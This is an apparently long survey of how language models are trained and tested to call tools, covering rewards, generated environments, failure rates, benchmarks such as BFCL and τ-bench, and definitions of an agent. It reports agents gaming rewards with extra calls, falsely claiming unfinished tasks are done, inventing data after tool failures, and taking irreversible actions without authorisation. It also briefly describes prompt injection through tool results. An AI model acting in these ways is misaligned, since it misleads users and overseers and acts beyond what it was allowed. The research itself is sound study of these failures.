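The three rewards produced nearly the same accuracy. Changing the training tasks mattered more, since the two step-by-step rewards had given only 47.2 and 48.9 with older training datasets. But only the outcome reward made hallucination worse. The reason is unclear, because the training included tasks where the model had to decline when no suitable tool was available.

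Partial credit also gives the model new ways to raise its score without doing the task better. If a reward counts how many of the reference calls appear in an attempt, extra calls can raise the score but never lower it, so *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) subtracts points for calls beyond a set allowance. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gives computer-use agents a bonus the first time they make a particular tool call, but only if the call runs successfully and does more than read data. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) gives partial credit only to failed attempts, where it can distinguish an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that made little progress.

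### Generating tools and tasks

Training can involve thousands of attempts at once, which rules out most real services because they may charge for calls or limit them, and a refund issued by mistake would pay out real money. Developers therefore build artificial environments, each with its own tools, data and tasks.

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools in total, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. For an online shop, for example, GPT-5 first lists ten tasks that customers might want done. It then designs a database to support them, fills it with sample orders, and writes the tools as ordinary code that reads and changes the database. Finally, for each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt. If any of this code fails to run, GPT-5 receives the error and tries again,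 up to five times. Generation cost about $57 per 100 environments.

In a sample of 100 of the environments, one AI reviewer found bugs in 74 and another in 83, and they judged that bugs made 12% to 14% of the tasks impossible. A checking program can therefore mark a good attempt as a failure, so the researchers had GPT-5 make the final decision after reading both the program's report and the record of the attempt. Qwen3-8B scored 65.9 on BFCL after training with this combined check, 60.0 with the program alone and 55.5 with an AI judge alone.

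Another option is to have a language model simulate the tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) points out that this works for search engines and other services that are hard to reproduce in code, but that simulated tools behave less consistently. Wang and colleagues compared coded tools with tools simulated by GPT-5 on the same tasks. The coded tools gave better results at all three model sizes, though on BFCL the advantage shrank from 13 points for the 8-billion-parameter model to 2.5 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

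*Agent-World* (2026), a project of Renmin University of China and ByteDance, uses data from the web instead of inventing it. Its 1,978 environments contain 19,822 tools. To create a task, software picks a chain of tools in which each call's output can serve as the next call's input, runs the chain, and has a model write a request that the chain would satisfy. The project keeps the task only if an agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts. After each round of training, another agent studies the trained model's failures and requests new tasks that target the model's weaknesses.

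### What developers disclose

Leading developers have published only some details of how they train their models to use tools. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek has described a pipeline that produced thousands of executable environments for DeepSeek-V3.2, and Alibaba's Tongyi team has described one that produces demonstrations for models to imitate. Neither company released its pipeline or environments. ByteDance has published more detail in its work on ReTool and Agent-World. OpenAI's function-calling guide is a manual for developers and doesn't describe training tasks or rewards.

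### Unfamiliar tools

*MATCH* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that imitation transfers poorly to new tools and unfamiliar arguments. Reinforcement learning can have the same problem if the training is too narrow. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model in 10 environments, its scores fell sharply, but they rose substantially with 100 environments and further with 526. Qian and colleagues encouraged transfer by randomising tool and argument names in some examples, so that the model had to read the descriptions.

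With 526 environments, Qwen3-8B improved on three benchmarks whose tools it had not trained on:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 (function calls) | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe (real MCP servers) | 6.7 | 11.2 |

This is good evidence of transfer, but the model still failed almost nine in ten tasks on real MCP servers. *Agent-World*'s results contradict the stronger claim in its abstract that its models consistently beat strong proprietary ones. On MCP-Mark, which includes tasks in GitHub and Notion, its 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%.

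Transfer also depends on the harness. Wang and colleagues trained a model while giving it only the most recent part of its history, as a harness that shortens the context would. The model solved 22.6% of τ²-bench tasks under the same limit but only 9.4% with its full history.

### Recovery and planning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to correct some failures without a search program like ToolLLM's. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the model's code crashed because it called `greedy`, a function it did not define. After receiving the error message, the model wrote that the functions had to be in the same place and corrected the code. The researchers had not deliberately included examples of such corrections.

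Lu and colleagues measured recovery more systematically. In 11.6% of BFCL conversations where a tool returned an error, the untrained Qwen3-8B responded to the first error without making another call and then failed the task. After training with their full method, the figure was 2.7%. In one task, the model had to start a car, and the tool returned an error because the doors had to be locked first. The untrained model asked the user whether to lock them. The trained model locked them, tried again, found that it also had to press the brake, and started the engine. The benchmark counts this as a success, though some users would prefer a model that asks before taking steps they didn't mention.

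The evidence that training improves longer plans is weaker. Qian and colleagues' training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on multi-turn tasks from 4.3% to 18.1%, but the other three models stayed below 4%. Wang and colleagues divided BFCL tasks by the number of calls they required. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on the simplest group and by 1.1 on the hardest. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from writing individual calls properly. Their reward enforced this by ending an attempt at the first badly formatted call.

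One reason may be that a model can't learn from tasks it never solves. Between 24% and 28% of the generated tasks remained unsolved throughout training, depending on the model. *ToolVision* (2026), a study of image tools, argues that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities that earlier fine-tuning has already introduced. ReTool is consistent with this, since its model learned from solutions that used code before reinforcement learning began.

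### Choosing not to call

A reward for the final answer doesn't penalize unnecessary calls as long as the answer is right. In Feng and colleagues' ReTool study, the share of answers that used code rose to nearly 98% during training. Hu and colleagues credit ReTool with reducing unnecessary calls, but the study reports that answers became about 40% shorter and doesn't show that unnecessary calls fell. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), calls also rose, from fewer than one per attempt to about one, while accuracy on number puzzles improved. More calls are not necessarily wasteful, and neither study counted how many were unnecessary.

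Qian and colleagues gave their models a web search tool and a set of questions that each required several facts. Training raised accuracy for all four models, but it didn't always raise the number of searches:

| Model | Searches per question, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.61 → 1.19 | 20.8 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.77 → 1.32 | 52.0 → 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.42 → 1.63 | 69.6 → 72.0 |
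| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 → 0.89 | 34.4 → 52.0 |

After training, the two larger Qwen models were better at not calling a tool when none of the available ones suited the request. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on this test rose from 56% to 85%. The smallest Qwen model's score fell from 82% to 56%, but the 82% is misleading because the model often failed to call tools it needed before training.

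Developers can also directly reward a model for avoiding unnecessary tool calls. *Synthesize and Reward* includes tasks where the model gets full marks only if it makes no call. *ToolVision* compares the model's attempts with and without tools before training, then rewards tool use only on questions where tools helped. Lu and colleagues halve the reward for a successful attempt that contains an extra call. Such penalties need care, because the IG-Search experiments showed that a large penalty for bad searches can make a model stop searching altogether.

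A model sometimes concludes that it shouldn't make a tool call and makes it anyway. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to set up two-factor authentication without giving it the user's phone number. In its reasoning, the model decided to ask for the number, but it then called the tool with "+1234567890". Across similar tests, the model identified the missing information 95% of the time but asked for it only 65% of the time.

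To correct this, they added a second training signal to the outcome reward. A frozen copy of the model calculates how probable each token is in the real situation and in an altered one where the phone number is available:

```text
score = log p(token | number missing) − log p(token | number available)
```

The formula resembles Toolformer's filter, which also compared a model's predictions under different contexts. Suppose a word in "What is your phone number?" has a probability of 0.30 when the phone number is missing and 0.15 when it is available. The word's score is log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69, and training makes the word more likely. An invented phone number should get a negative score. Unlike the group advantage, this signal can reward one sentence of an attempt and penalise the next.

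Training with both signals raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multi-turn tasks to 55.2%, compared with 53.0% with the outcome reward alone. When the model had decided to ask or to take another step first, it made the call anyway 4.5% of the time, down from 17.4% before training. But when it had no tools, it still hallucinated a tool in 56.1% of cases.

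## How tool calls fail and how reliability is measured

A model can go wrong at any point between reading a request and telling the user that the job is done. The earlier request for a flight from London to Lisbon on 12 March, with an entry in the calendar, can fail in all of these ways:

| Where the failure arises | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call | The model quotes a fare from memory, or searches for flights when the user only asked what "layover" means |
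| Choosing a tool | It calls a hotel search |
| Naming the tool | It calls `book_flight`, which does not exist |
| Writing the arguments | It searches for 12 April |
| Reading the result | It takes the arrival time for the departure time |
| Reporting to the user | It says the flight is in the calendar, although that call failed |
| Stopping | It adds the flight and then keeps searching |

A harness can easily catch the call to `book_flight`, because the name isn't on its list of tools, but not the search for 12 April, which is a valid call that returns real flights.

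### Missing, needless and mistaken calls

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. In 750 tasks the model needed a tool, and the tool's result deliberately contradicted what the model was likely to remember, so an answer from memory would be wrong. The other 250 needed no tool. The table gives failure rates for some of the models, as percentages of the relevant tasks:

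| Model | Skipped a needed call | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Called needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

When a task needed a tool, skipping the call was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Needless calls were rare outside the Llama family. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as the bigger Llama model and made no needless calls.

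Soni's prompt specified when the models should call a tool and when they should answer directly, which probably kept needless calls low. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool about 20% of the time when no available tool was relevant, and that the rate for open models reached 37.5%.

An unnecessary tool can make a model less accurate even if the model never calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on the same 500 questions with and without a related tool that they didn't need. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions recovered up to 45.6 percentage points of accuracy, but it also made models use the tool less when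 they did need it.

There is less evidence on how often models choose the wrong tool. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a study of models that work with images, training cut repeated calls from 13.5% to 1.0% of all calls. Choosing the wrong tool was then the most common fault, as it was for every other model in the comparison.

Invented tools were a serious problem in the Gorilla tests, where models had to recall API names from memory. Models are less likely to invent tools when the context includes schemas, but *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) still lists calls to nonexistent tools among the common errors of the 24 models tested, along with missing and incorrect parameters.

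Rates of argument errors vary widely between models. On the hardest tasks in *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), MiniMax-M2 left out a required parameter 13.4 times per task and Claude Opus 4.6 0.3 times. Models also supply wrong values. For example, in one conversation in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service, the user wanted to exchange a lamp for a dimmer one, preferably with a mains adapter, and GPT-4o failed to find the only suitable lamp in the shop's database.

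### Misread results and false reports

Models are most likely to invent a result when a tool's failure isn't clearly marked. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure. A weather service that returns an empty forecast with the status "OK" is therefore more dangerous than one that returns an error. Adding one sentence that named a failure state for the agent to report cut the rate about tenfold.

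An agent can also read every result correctly and still tell the user that an unfinished task is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service conversations from eight model families. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, but in only 3% of the failed phone-company ones. In the phone-company tasks, the simulated customer could check on the phone whether the repair had worked. This may explain the low rate, though one such setting is not enough to be sure.

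False reports also occur in programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to give every table in a database the same indexes. Its code skipped some tables, but two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete."

Prompts that press a model for an answer may also make false claims of success more likely. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found such claims in 22.8% of responses from six models after a tool had failed. For the three models tested first, the rate was 85% when the prompt forced a choice between set answers and close to zero when the prompt was neutral. The tasks differed as well as the prompts, so the wording may not be the only cause.

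Using another language model to review the conversation is a poor safeguard. Advani tried five models as judges, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The judges tended to rate a task as successful when the closing message sounded confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on.

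Some agents have the opposite problem: they complete the task but don't stop. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of simulated robots, InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts but failed to report success in 201 of them. In most of those, it kept moving. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success only four times. Agents also stop too early, as when a τ-bench user wanted a wrong address corrected on all orders and GPT-4o checked only one.

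### How errors compound

If a task requires ten tool calls, each call succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent, all ten calls succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To complete nine out of ten such tasks, a model would need to get about 99% of its calls right.

Failures are rarely independent, though. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and a model gets every call right in those and 90% right in the hard ones. It still gets 95% of calls right on average, but it now completes (1 + 0.9¹⁰) / 2 = 67% of the tasks, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer of them. If all ten calls in a task always succeeded or failed together, it would complete 95%.

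Recovering from errors also raises the success rate. A model that notices and corrects half of its failed calls completes 97.5% of the steps, and it completes all ten steps 78% of the time. Some mistakes, such as looking up the same order twice, do no harm.

Other effects lower the figure. A success rate measured on single calls may not hold late in a long task, when the context is longer and contains the model's own mistakes. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separated these two effects with artificial tasks in which each result determined the next tool and its argument. They tested models with a corrected history, in which all earlier calls were right, and with the history the model had produced itself. These are the percentages of correct calls for Llama-3.1-8B:

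| Calls in the chain | Corrected history | Model's own history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 59.2 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 36.5 |
| 6 | 57.2 | 17.9 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 17.4 |

The values in the middle column fall only because the chains get longer. The gap between the columns comes from the model's earlier mistakes, which reduce its accuracy by more than two-thirds in chains of six calls.

Much of that gap is due to the scoring, as Noorain and colleagues point out. They counted a call as correct only if it matched the original reference chain. After a mistake, the model had no way to learn the numbers in that chain, so none of the 869 calls that followed a mistake counted as correct. They then rescored the same calls, counting each as correct if it was right for the number the model actually had. On this measure, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by a relative 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and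 32% for another small model. Tests that compare a chain of calls with a fixed reference can therefore make recovery look impossible.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Gorilla team turned its method of checking calls into a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which many of the training projects in the previous section used. The first version, from 2024, used single-turn requests, some needing several calls at once, and graded most responses by AST matching. Version 2 added "live" tests based on functions and requests from users. According to the Gorilla project's release notes, version 3 added multi-turn conversations in September 2024. In July 2025, version 4 added web search, memory and tests of whether format changes affect a model's calls.

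BFCL also tests whether a model can refrain from calling a tool. In an irrelevance test, the model gets a question and only tools that can't help answer it, such as a weather tool for a question about the area of a triangle. It passes if it makes no call. A model that never calls a tool would get full marks, so the irrelevance score is informative only alongside a score for making necessary calls. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found almost perfect irrelevance scores among models that could barely call tools.

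Version 4 gives most of the weight to longer tasks. The documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, gives the formula for the overall score, and *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) explains how the agentic part divides:

| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agentic: web search | 20% |
| Agentic: memory | 20% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 30% |
| Single-turn, live | 10% |
| Single-turn, other | 10% |
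| Irrelevance | 10% |

A model with 95 on each of the last three parts, 50 on multi-turn conversations and 40 on both agentic parts would score 0.3 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 59.5. The weights suit current models. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score close to the maximum on the older single-turn tests and fail the multi-turn ones.

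Half of the 800 conversations in BFCL's multi-turn test contain a turn where a necessary tool or piece of information is missing, and under BFCL's task definition, the model should ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the scoring program skips this turn, so a model gets no credit for asking "Which stock?" and no immediate penalty for buying one at random. The simulated user also follows a fixed script, so a model that asks a second question gets no answer and fails.

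Each of these conversations is paired with a version in which nothing is missing. Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to measure whether a model acts when it has the information it needs and refrains from acting when it doesn't. A model that always acts or never acts scores 50.

| Model | Official score on the incomplete conversations | Correct decisions to act or hold back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 80.7 |
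| Gemma-4-31B | 50.7 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 77.1 |

GPT-5.4 made the best decisions of the seven models in this comparison but ranked sixth by official score. When the researchers added a line telling it not to ask questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but its decisions did not detectably improve. Some of the multi-turn gains in the training studies could therefore come from models becoming more ready to act.

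### τ-bench and repeated success

τ-bench, from the company Sierra, has an agent serve a simulated customer. The original version has 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets tools for reading and changing a database, along with a written policy, such as that the shop exchanges only delivered orders. A language model plays the customer from private instructions and reveals its wishes during the conversation.

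When the conversation ends, software compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent told the customer any required facts. In one task, the customer returns a water bottle and wants to know two possible savings. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent can still pass if it returns the bottle without first getting the confirmation that the policy requires, a gap that Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge.

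A company that serves thousands of customers also needs an agent to succeed every time. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate is:

```text
pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. With three successes in four attempts, C(3, 2) = 3 and C(4, 2) = 6, so pass^2 for that task is 3/6, or 0.5. The older measure, pass@k, requires only one success among k attempts. In this example pass@2 is 1, because any two of the four attempts include a success.

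Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on pass^k. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^8 of 50%, while one that solves every task half of the time has a pass^8 of 0.5⁸ = 0.4%. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on average and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard, so it solved some tasks much more reliably than others.

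*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have tools of their own. The agent can turn on roaming for a line, but only the customer can turn off the phone's airplane mode, so the agent has to explain what to do. Software then checks conditions such as whether the phone has a connection. Success rates fell by around 20 points when models had to guide a customer instead of controlling all the tools themselves.

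The customer's tools also made the simulation more accurate. The simulated customer's error rate was 16% in the phone tasks and 40% in the shop tasks. For critical errors, the rates were 6% and 12%. Even an accurate simulation may not behave like real customers, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

The answer keys had faults too. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because the others had problems such as wrong expected values or answers that broke the airline's own policy. On these 26, an agent with 78.5% accuracy scored lower on outcome consistency (0.50) than one with 32.1% accuracy (0.69). An agent can score well on consistency by failing every time, which is why pass^k counts only repeated success.

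### Where the strongest models stand

Developers have mostly solved the older tests, but newer versions remain hard. The scores in the next table come from LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement, and the official pages for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and its harder successor, Terminal-Bench 3.0. The *tau-bench* page recorded a Sierra evaluation that was still on the official board in October 2026. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks.

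| Test | Score | Model and setup |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, phone company | 97.8% | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 trials, GPT-5.2 as the customer |
| τ²-bench, average of all three fields | 87.9% | Same |
| τ³-bench, banking | About 25% | GPT-5.2 with high reasoning |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.4% | GPT-5.5 in the Codex CLI harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 34.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness |

Scores on the phone company's tasks are now too close to the maximum to separate the best models. In the original 2025 tests, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks. The banking tasks, which Sierra introduced in March 2026, require the agent to find the right rules and tools in 698 documents. Even when GPT-5.2 received exactly the documents it needed, it solved only 40% of the banking tasks, so search was not its only difficulty.

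Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Claude Code harness and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a gap barely larger than the margin of error.

The best recent evidence on repeated success comes from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave models 507 tasks in shops, hotels, insurance, a bank and a consulting firm, and ran each task 20 times. Their software checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the database and no others.

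| Model | Average success | All 20 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 |

Claude Opus 5 averaged only nine points higher than Kimi-K3 but succeeded every time on more than twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, about the same as Kimi-K3. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but few of them reliably.

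These results also add to the doubts about BFCL's multi-turn score. Qwen3.5-9B beat GPT-5.4 by about 20 points on the conversations that Liu and Han examined, but in this test of finished work it averaged 5.7%, compared with 65.4% for GPT-5.4.

Li, Ko and colleagues classified most of the strongest models' failures as failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, including 96% of Claude Opus 5's and 97% of GPT-6 Astra's. Some agents carried on as if the action had succeeded. The researchers assigned each failure to one category based on visible signs in its record, so the percentages don't prove what caused the failures.

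### Why tool results are untrusted

Of these tests, only AgentDojo, which Li, Ko and colleagues mention as a test of security, allows for someone trying to mislead the agent. In real use, a tool may return a web page, review or email from a stranger. As OpenAI warned when it launched function calling, such text can lead a model to act against the user's wishes, because the model cannot reliably tell information from instructions.

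Models can rely too heavily on even a simple status message. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a form to return a purchase, and the test environment sent back a false confirmation. The model declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

Developers can train models to ignore instructions in tool results, but training can't guarantee that they always will. Developers can also limit a model's permissions, which the harness enforces whatever the model writes. If an assistant that summarises email has no tool for sending messages, nothing in an email can make it send one. Other possible limits include read-only access, access to only one customer's account and a spending cap.

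When an assistant does need to take an action, the harness can ask the user to approve it first. For a payment, the request should show the recipient and amount from the call itself, since the model's description could be wrong. Users who must approve every small step may stop reading the requests, so confirmation is most useful for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

Confirmation protects against ordinary mistakes as well as hostile text. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) restarted agents based on two small Qwen models from 1,036 points in simulated tasks. At each point, they made the agent take a particular kind of step, such as asking the user a question or searching for information, and then let it continue freely. For every kind of step, 3% to 5% of attempts included an irreversible action without the necessary authorisation. The rate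 was 4.3% even when the agent first asked the user a question, so a harness needs to check for approval at the moment of the action.

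## Whether a model that emits tool calls is an agent

The words "passive" and "active" have no settled meaning in AI, though writers often call language models passive and agents active. The words mark at least four distinctions, and a system can be passive by one and active by another.

### Four uses of "passive" and "active"

One use of "agent" concerns what starts a system. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) calls models passive because they produce output only in response to specific input, whereas agents have some autonomy. In practice the distinction is unclear. A coding agent may work alone for hours, but only after someone has typed a task. If a timer sends a model the prompt "check the inbox" every morning, the user sees an assistant that starts by itself, though the model is still responding to a prompt.

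Fei and colleagues use "passive" and "active" to describe how a model gets its tools. In their view, a harness that puts every tool schema in the context turns models into "passive selectors", and a model becomes active when it requests a tool it lacks. Even a model that is active in this sense may do nothing until a user gives it a task, such as debugging a file.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, study assistants that offer help without being asked. A reactive assistant schedules a meeting when the user tells it to, while a proactive one offers to schedule a meeting when an email suggests one. Their model receives a stream of events, such as new emails and keystrokes, and after each one it either proposes a task or stays silent. The user accepts or rejects each proposal, and silence counts as correct if the user needed nothing.

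The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on 6,790 simulated events and tested it on 233 others. A second model, trained to imitate human judges, assessed the results. Qwen2-7B reached an F1 score (which penalises both unwanted offers and missed needs) of 66.47%, so it was still wrong fairly often. It also depended on software to feed it events and on a user to approve its ideas, so Plaat and colleagues could still call it passive.

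The last use concerns learning. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues draw on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which a brain reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it senses by revising its predictions or changing the world. Living things have to learn how their own actions will affect them, whereas generative AI learns "passive models" from data others recorded. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that testing a model by acting on the world is essential to genuine understanding.

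Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, use the same theory but think the difference is mostly one of degree. A model's text already affects the world when people publish it, carry out plans it contains, pass it to other software or change their minds after reading it. In 2023, models mostly lacked a fast way to perceive those effects. Kulveit and colleagues counted web search and training environments with rewards as minimal versions of this feedback. Developers could tighten it by training later models on what happened when people used earlier ones, or by updating a single model continuously.

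Tool loops have narrowed the gap since then. A model in a loop reads the results of its own calls, and reinforcement learning trains it on the consequences of those calls, though usually in artificial environments. ToolLLaMA shows that a model can fit one of the four uses without fitting another. It makes long chains of calls, which seems active, but it learned to do so entirely from recordings of ChatGPT.

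### Definitions from the 1990s

Researchers had trouble defining "agent" long before language models. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) repeats a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is embarrassing for the rest of AI.

The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook. Under it, a system counts as an agent if we can regard it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on them. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that if reading input counts as perceiving and writing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig may have accepted this, since Franklin and Graesser also quote the textbook's caveat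 that the notion is meant for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents.

Wooldridge and Jennings set a higher bar. Their "weak notion" of agency requires four properties:

- Autonomy: the system works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it responds in good time to changes in its environment.
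- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

One of their examples is the softbot, a software robot that other researchers had described in 1994. Its effectors are typed commands such as `mv`, which moves a file, and its sensors are commands such as `ls`, which lists files. A language model with access to a terminal works much the same way.

Wooldridge and Jennings's stronger notion of agency adds concepts that people normally apply to one another, such as belief and intention. These concepts are easy to apply even to simple devices. Wooldridge and Jennings quote an argument that one can coherently describe a light switch as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is useless because everyone knows how a switch works. But for a system too complicated to follow mechanically, this kind of description can be the simplest. If we assume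 that a model wants a cheap flight, we can easily predict that it will search Stansted after finding Heathrow too expensive, which nobody could predict from its billions of weights. The usefulness of the assumption doesn't show that the model wants anything in the way a person does.

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition of an autonomous agent that would exclude ordinary programs. Under their definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A spell checker run on a finished document usually doesn't qualify either, though one that monitors and corrects text as the writer types might.

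A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, since turning on the heating changes the temperature it will measure. They accept this as a strange borderline case. The requirement that an agent pursue "its own agenda" is also weaker than it sounds, because the designer of a software agent can supply the goals. But they add that an agent needs nobody to feed it input or to interpret and use its output, and a language model without a harness needs someone to do both.

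### Loops, adaptation and frames of reference

A simpler definition has caught on among people who build software on language models: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison (2025) settled on this wording in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. He had earlier collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which a model sorted into 13 groups. The goal allows the loop to end. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because in some systems another model does.

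This definition has the advantage that a programmer can check whether a system meets it by reading the code. It doesn't measure how well the model chooses, so a system whose model repeats the same failed call until the step limit would qualify. Willison also separates being an agent from having agency. People form their own goals and can take responsibility for what they do, and he thinks AI agents can do neither.

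Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for something in the choice itself. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

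```text
Go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
Go left:  0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30
```

If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with a probability of only 0.1, the two results swap. A mouse that has had the chance to learn this will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if the pipe gets wider, so the rock isn't an agent, however well it blocked the pipe before.

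This test excludes the thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The trained policy is frozen and generally fails the test, while the training process passes.

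Language models are an awkward case for this view because their weights are frozen but their context isn't. If the schema for a tool called `archive` includes a warning that the tool now deletes files, a capable model will probably stop using it to store them. In a loop, the model might also learn this from the results of its calls. Whether its policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. The rule for choosing the next call changes during the task, but the complete rule, which covers every history the model could read, stays the same as long as the weights do. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables, and how finely they are divided, can determine whether their method finds an agent.

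The main claim of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) is that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the system itself doesn't settle. The paper defines an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It argues that applying any of these four conditions first requires such a choice.

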